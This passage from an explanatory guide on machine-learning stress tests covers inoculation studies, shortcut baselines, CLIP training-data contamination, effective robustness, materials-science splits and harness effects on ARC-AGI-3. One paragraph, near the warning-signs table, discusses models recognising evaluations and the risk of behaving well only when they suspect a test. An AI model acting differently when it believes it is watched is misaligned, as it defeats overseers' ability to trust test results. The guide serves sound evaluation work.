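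| Numerical reasoning | ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and the simpler model with 750 | Ordinary accuracy falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD (a distracting sentence at the end of the passage) | 400 examples closed over 60% of BiDAF's gap | Ordinary accuracy falls |

The result for numerical reasoning is suspicious, since a model can hardly learn arithmetic from 100 sentences. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on the test. 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". A model that learned to label such hypotheses "neutral" would do well on the stress test and worse on ordinary pairs, where the phrases don't predict the label. Similarly, in Adversarial SQuAD, a model could learn to ignore the last sentence of every passage.

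The method isn't very informative for a test in which nearly every item has the same label. In Naik and colleagues' antonym test, every answer is "contradiction", so a model can close the gap by always giving that answer, but it would then fail on ordinary pairs.

A closed gap can also be misleading when ordinary accuracy stays high. The model that Naik and colleagues retrained had learned to ignore one tautology but not another. ESIM may likewise have learned from its 100 examples to ignore the words "and true is true" without relying any less on word overlap in general.

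### Learning the test instead of the skill

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Diversify Your Datasets* by making the extra training examples differ from the test examples in a controlled way. They used BERT trained on MultiNLI and wrote templates for two kinds of inference.

One kind of example tested reasoning about numbers. "My marriage lasted more than 7 years", for instance, entails that it lasted more than 2 years but leaves open whether it lasted 8. Before the extra training, BERT scored 39.8%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. After training on about 10,000 examples it seemed to have learned the skill, and after 100,000 it was nearly perfect. A tester using Liu and colleagues' method would have concluded that MultiNLI simply had too few such examples.

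Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on other ranges. It did well on new sentences with numbers from 30 to 49, but its accuracy stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. They suggest it had mostly memorised the order of the numbers in the training range. The sentences used the same templates throughout, so unfamiliar grammar can't explain the difference.

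The other kind of inference involved two ways of expressing the same event, as in "lend Italy some land" and "lend some land to Italy". At first, BERT answered "entailment" to almost everything, including false conclusions such as that someone had promised to lend Italy itself. After extra training on 4,000 examples, it got about 90% of the contradictions right, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only about two points. It coped well with verbs it had not seen in the extra training. But it did worse on complex sentences when Rozen and colleagues trained it only on simple ones than when they trained it on complex ones.

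A builder who uses inoculation should hold out a second stress set that tests the same skill with different wording, numbers or grammar. If training on examples from the first set improves scores on both, the model has probably learned something general.

The amount of training matters too. A tester who had given BERT only a few hundred numerical examples might have concluded that it couldn't learn them, even within one range. A report of "no change" should include the number of training examples and a curve showing whether accuracy was still rising when training stopped.

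Testers often can't retrain a commercial model, but they can put worked examples in its prompt, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did for arithmetic problems containing irrelevant statements. If the examples help, the model may have failed because the task was unclear. If they don't, retraining might still help, because a few examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights.

### Can a shortcut pass or fail the test?

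A model can also choose the correct answer without using the information the test is meant to make it use. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes checks for this in medical questions that combine text with images, such as scans. When the testers removed the images, leading models often still chose the correct answer. The text or the answer options may sometimes have been enough, or the models may have remembered the questions.

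The testers also replaced the wrong answer options with irrelevant ones, which sharply raised GPT-5's score. Other trivial changes to the prompt could make a model change its answer. A test builder who changes the options along with the stressor therefore can't tell which change affected the score.

Removing the input also shows how much room a stress test has to reveal damage. Suppose that a model answers 80% of questions correctly with clear scans, 60% with blurred ones and 40% with none. The blur costs 20 points, which seems moderate. But the scans contributed only 40 points in the first place, so the blur has destroyed half of their value:

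(a_clear − a_blurred) / (a_clear − a_blank) = (80 − 60) / (80 − 40) = 0.5.

If the model had scored 75% without any scan, even the worst blur would have lowered its score by only about five points, and the tester might have called the model robust.

Two simple baselines can expose many shortcuts before the main test. One is the model with the important input removed. The other is a handful of rules based on word counts, common phrases or the position of the right option, like the three rules Liu and colleagues used on the numerical test. If either scores well above guessing, the builder should rewrite the items.

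Shortcuts can also cause failures. For example, a model may tend to choose the first option and lose points when the right answer comes last. The tester can detect this by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. If the model answers a medical question correctly in one order and incorrectly in another, it has a real weakness, but the weakness is sensitivity to option order rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

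A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. This shows that models can often tell the difference when asked, but not that they act on it. The risk is greatest in tests of conduct, such as whether an agent respects a restriction under pressure, because a model could behave well only because it suspects a test. Testers can check for this by comparing the model's behaviour on test items with its behaviour on similar requests from real users.

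The following table lists common warning signs and what to do about them.

| Symptom | Likely artefact | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Every model scores zero above a certain size | Impossible items, or answers longer than the limit | Run a solver on every item and calculate the length of the shortest answer |
| Answers are correct as far as they go but unfinished | The output limit, or a model that abbreviates | Record why each answer ended and ask for the solution in parts |
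| Accuracy falls suddenly as problems get longer | Slips that add up over many steps | Plot accuracy against the number of steps and test single steps |
| Several strong models give the same "wrong" answer | A mistake in the key | Have experts solve the item without seeing the key |
| People's accuracy falls as much as the model's | Items that are unclear or harder for everyone | Test suitable people on both sets under the same conditions |
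| Accuracy falls on a new set even without the stressor | A change in how the builder found or filtered examples | Collect a no-stressor control and fresh votes on both sets |
| A few training examples close the gap | A fixed phrase or pattern in the test | Score the retrained model on a second set with different wording or numbers |
| Extra training closes the gap but lowers ordinary accuracy | Unbalanced labels or words that give away the answer | Count the labels and score a few simple rules |
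| The model does well without the picture or passage | Clues in the question or options, or a remembered question | Remove the input and rewrite the options |
| Answers change when the options change order | A preference for certain positions | Repeat each question in several orders |
| The model behaves better in tests than in use | Recognition of the test | Compare its behaviour on similar requests from real users |

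## Checking that the test is still out of distribution

Whether a dataset is out of distribution depends on the model's training data as well as the dataset, so a tester has to check again for every new model. For example, ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's objects, is out of distribution for a classifier trained on ImageNet's photographs, but not for one trained on millions of drawings.

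In *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a call for research proposals, Steinhardt noted that training on a large general collection often closes much of the robustness gap if the collection overlaps with the stress test. He asked for realistic shifts that "escape the pre-training distribution". Few shifts designed to differ from ImageNet are still out of distribution for models trained on LAION's hundreds of millions of web images, which is why LAION-C uses such strange distortions.

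### Removing near copies from CLIP's training data

CLIP learns from pictures and their captions, and classifies a new picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. Versions trained on LAION do far better on drawings than ImageNet classifiers do. This may be because they learned to recognise objects in any style, or because their training data included the test pictures or very similar ones.

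Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They used a CLIP model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two pictures by the angle between their lists. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings had a near duplicate in LAION, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the drawings that had near duplicates, but 35% of those whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38.

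This correlation doesn't prove that the similar pictures helped, because objects that people often draw may also be easier to recognise. The researchers therefore removed the similar pictures and retrained CLIP. For each test picture t, they removed every LAION picture x that was closer to it than anything in ImageNet:

s(x, t) > max_z s(z, t), with z in ImageNet's training set.

The full training set had about 201 million pictures, including ImageNet's. After some were removed, the remaining data were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet is.

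| Test set | Pictures removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |

A model trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's advantage was therefore about 36 points, and the closest pictures accounted for only about five of them.

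### Removing a whole style

That procedure removed sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch of a dog, but it left many sketches of cats. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attempt to remove every rendition. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept its fine texture, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures accepted into a category belonged there, which left 57 million natural pictures and 16 million renditions.

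They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because in several of them, including ImageNet-R, at least 5% of the pictures were in the wrong style. They then trained CLIP from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
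| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP recognised fewer than half as many renditions when its training data contained none. The natural-only set also lacked LAION's many ambiguous pictures, but their absence can't be the main cause of the drop, since adding renditions alone restored all the lost accuracy. CLIP lost about the same proportion of its accuracy with training sets of 4 million pictures as with 57 million.

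The two studies reached different results because they removed different things. The 2023 study removed near copies of the test images but left around 11 million renditions in the training data. CLIP can therefore do well without having seen near copies, but only if it has seen other images in the same style. The 2023 study left open the possibility that CLIP combines what it learned from sketches of cats with what it learned from photographs of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs. That would be a useful skill, but ImageNet-R tested a different one in ImageNet classifiers, the ability to handle an unfamiliar style.

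Some ability carried over from photographs, because 17.8% is well above guessing. Part of that score may come from renditions that the classifiers missed, since 2% of 57 million pictures is more than a million. Builders who check training data for contamination should therefore search for the stressor itself as well as copies of the test items.

### Effective robustness with different training data

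Differences in training data also distort effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the stress test exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Researchers usually measure ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. For a CLIP model that never trained on ImageNet, ImageNet is already a shifted test, so the model's score there understates its accuracy on data like its own training data. The line fitted to relate the two accuracies then predicts a low accuracy on the stress test, and the model looks robust when it beats that prediction.

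Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of ordinary test can reverse which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, another collection of captioned pictures. The YFCC models generally looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when ordinary accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was measured on a test set drawn from YFCC.

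Their correction predicts stressed accuracy from both ordinary tests at once. With L(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), the predicted accuracy β satisfies

L(β) = w₁L(a₁) + w₂L(a₂) + b,

where a₁ and a₂ are the model's accuracies on the two ordinary tests, and w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting many models. Shi and colleagues fitted this formula to 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture. The averages below cover ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

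| | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | ImageNet and LAION tests together |
|---|---|---|
| How well the fit predicts ImageNet-R accuracy (R²) | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Average effective robustness of LAION models | +6.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Average effective robustness of ImageNet models | −5.1 points | 0.0 points |

The LAION models' apparent robustness disappeared. A test set drawn from LAION presumably contains drawings too, so accuracy on it already reflects some skill at recognising them. The correction removes only the claim that the LAION models cope unusually well with unfamiliar data. They are still just as good at recognising drawings, so someone who needs to classify drawings should still prefer them.

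The prediction was less accurate for models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION were still 7.5 points above the prediction on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8. The method also requires a labelled test set for each source of training data. Shi and colleagues could build these for public collections by matching captions to class names, but if a company keeps its model's training data secret, nobody outside the company can do so.

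### Splits that stay within the training range

With CLIP, the training data included the stressed condition. The opposite error is to withhold a condition successfully and assume that the test must therefore be hard. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) found this error in tests of models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements.

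They built more than 700 tests from three databases. Each test withheld a whole group of materials, such as all those containing magnesium or sharing a particular crystal symmetry. These groups are out of distribution in the sense that they were selected by a different rule from the training data, yet the models did well on most of them. In one database, a neural network reached an R² above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that withheld a single element. A much simpler model made of decision trees did so on 68%.

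To find out why, Li and colleagues checked whether the withheld materials lay among the training materials:

1. They represented each material as a list of numbers, usually the one that the trained network had computed for it.
2. They used UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar items close together, to place all the materials on a two-dimensional map.
3. At each test material's position z, they estimated the density of the n training materials, d(z) = (1/n) Σᵢ K(z − zᵢ), where K is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby materials more weight.
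4. They counted a test material as outside the training range if this density was below 0.001.

| Withheld from training | Share of test materials inside the training range |
|---|---|
| Materials with any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Materials containing magnesium | 76% |
| Materials containing oxygen | 13% |

The map suggests that large networks succeeded on materials with five or more elements mostly by interpolating between training materials, although other researchers had cited this success as a sign that the networks can extrapolate. Symmetry is also a poor guide to novelty, since slightly stretching a cubic crystal changes its symmetry class. A training set without cubic crystals can still contain structures nearly identical to them.

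The map is only a rough guide, because some materials in dense regions still had large errors. It could also be circular, because a network that represents an unfamiliar material as similar to familiar ones would place it in a dense region. Two results make this less worrying. The map for the fifth row used properties chosen by people instead of numbers from a network. In the oxygen test, R² was close to zero for materials outside the range but above 0.9 for the few inside.

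More training data steadily reduced errors on materials with five or more elements. But when Li and colleagues withheld hydrogen from the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds about five times as large. A developer who tested only on the easier split, materials with five or more elements, would wrongly expect more data to help with hydrogen compounds too.

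### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI series of tests, set out to make a test that no model had seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of "never-before-seen" environments, in the first major format change since the series began in 2019. Each environment in the resulting test, ARC-AGI-3, is a turn-based grid game without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine the rules in harder ways.

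*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores models on the levels they complete and how many actions they take compared with people. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a model that takes twice as many as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed levels or that it solved them using more actions than people need.

The best model scored 0.50% when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games that ARC Prize keeps private, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. The harness is the program that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

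The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it grows too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
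| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is evidence about the models, because ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare them. The models probably didn't memorise solutions from the web, since the test games are not public. But the 25 public games show what the hidden ones are like, and developers could have trained on similar puzzles during the six months between the two scores. The scores don't show whether the models got better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems or had practised this type of game. Either way, the best model in September handled the format much better than the best model in March.

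The model and the games are the same in both columns, so the gap comes from how the model was tested, specifically what it could retain while playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described this problem in July. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

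Comparing scores from the two harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol, not 92.

Comparing models requires results from the same harness for all of them, but someone choosing a model to use needs results from the harness closest to the intended product. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of results. It does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

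### Keeping a test new

Builders have four main ways to slow this ageing, and each leaves something that models can still become familiar with.

| Remedy | What can still become familiar | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items private | The format, and any item sent to a developer's servers | Outsiders can't check the items or run the test |
| Generate new items for each run | The templates and the kinds of problem | Sets may differ in difficulty |
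| Keep the stressor secret | Similar stressors that a developer happens to train on | Outsiders can't judge whether the stressor is relevant |
| Replace items with ones dated after training | Events that resemble earlier ones | The builder must know when training ended and keep collecting |

Private items protect against memorised answers but restrict independent research. ARC-AGI-3 has 55 semi-private games for official evaluations and 55 private ones for competitions. *Schema* (2026), which presents a method for learning the games' rules, reports results only on the 25 public games because the others aren't available for general academic use. Public games may also be a poor substitute. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in its 2026 competition found that results on them didn't reliably predict the leaderboard score.

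Newly generated items don't help much if a model has practised the template they come from. A secret stressor protects against this, but only until the builder reveals it. Dated replacement works best in fields where new labelled cases keep arriving, such as weather forecasting. It is the only one of the four methods that also captures changes in the world.

Any replacement makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose that model A scores 60% on the 2026 set and model B scores 70% on the 2027 set. The builder can separate the models' difference from the sets' difference by running A on the new set too:

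a_B,new − a_A,old = (a_B,new − a_A,new) + (a_A,new − a_A,old).

If A scores 66% on the 2027 set, B is only four points better, and the other six points come from the change of set. This comparison requires continued access to the old model and harness. If A does worse on the new set, the new items may be harder, or A may have been trained on the old ones. Testing people on both sets, as Shankar and colleagues did for ImageNetV2, helps distinguish these explanations.

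In *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that safety testing should stop relying on a fixed test, because threats change after a system passes and testers can't list every danger in advance. They want AI systems to be "antifragile", a term Nassim Taleb coined for things that improve under stress. Developers would keep exposing a system to new stressors in safe conditions, learn from its failures and add them to the next round of tests. Jin and Lee treat the claim that a system has passed "*the* robustness test" as a warning sign.

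They define the robustness gap at time t as

Δ(t) = V(π*) − V(π_t),

where V is how well a way of acting works in the real world, π* is the best possible way and π_t is the one that looks best given what developers currently believe. A system is antifragile if the average gap falls as testing continues, and fragile if it rises.

Their practical case is stronger than their mathematical one. ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how quickly a fixed test can lose its difficulty. But they also claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable, and the theorem behind that claim shows only that someone could construct mistaken beliefs that lead to disaster, not that developers will hold them. Nobody can calculate the gap Δ(t) for a real system, because that requires knowing the best possible way to act. Testers would have to estimate it from stress-test scores, and if the stressors keep changing, the estimate could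 shrink just because a later round was easier.

Jin and Lee also acknowledge that repeated testing takes computing power that small groups may lack, and that published failures can help attackers. They reject the argument that simpler certification justifies a fixed test's blind spots. But a regulator who has to apply the same standard to two companies a year apart may still need a fixed test.

A builder can keep results partly comparable across years by splitting the test into a frozen part and a part that changes every year. The builder runs every model on both parts and reruns at least one old model on the changing part each year. Suppose the two parts test the same stressors at similar difficulty. If new models beat the old one by 20 points on the frozen items but by only five on the fresh ones, the frozen items have probably become familiar and the builder should retire them.
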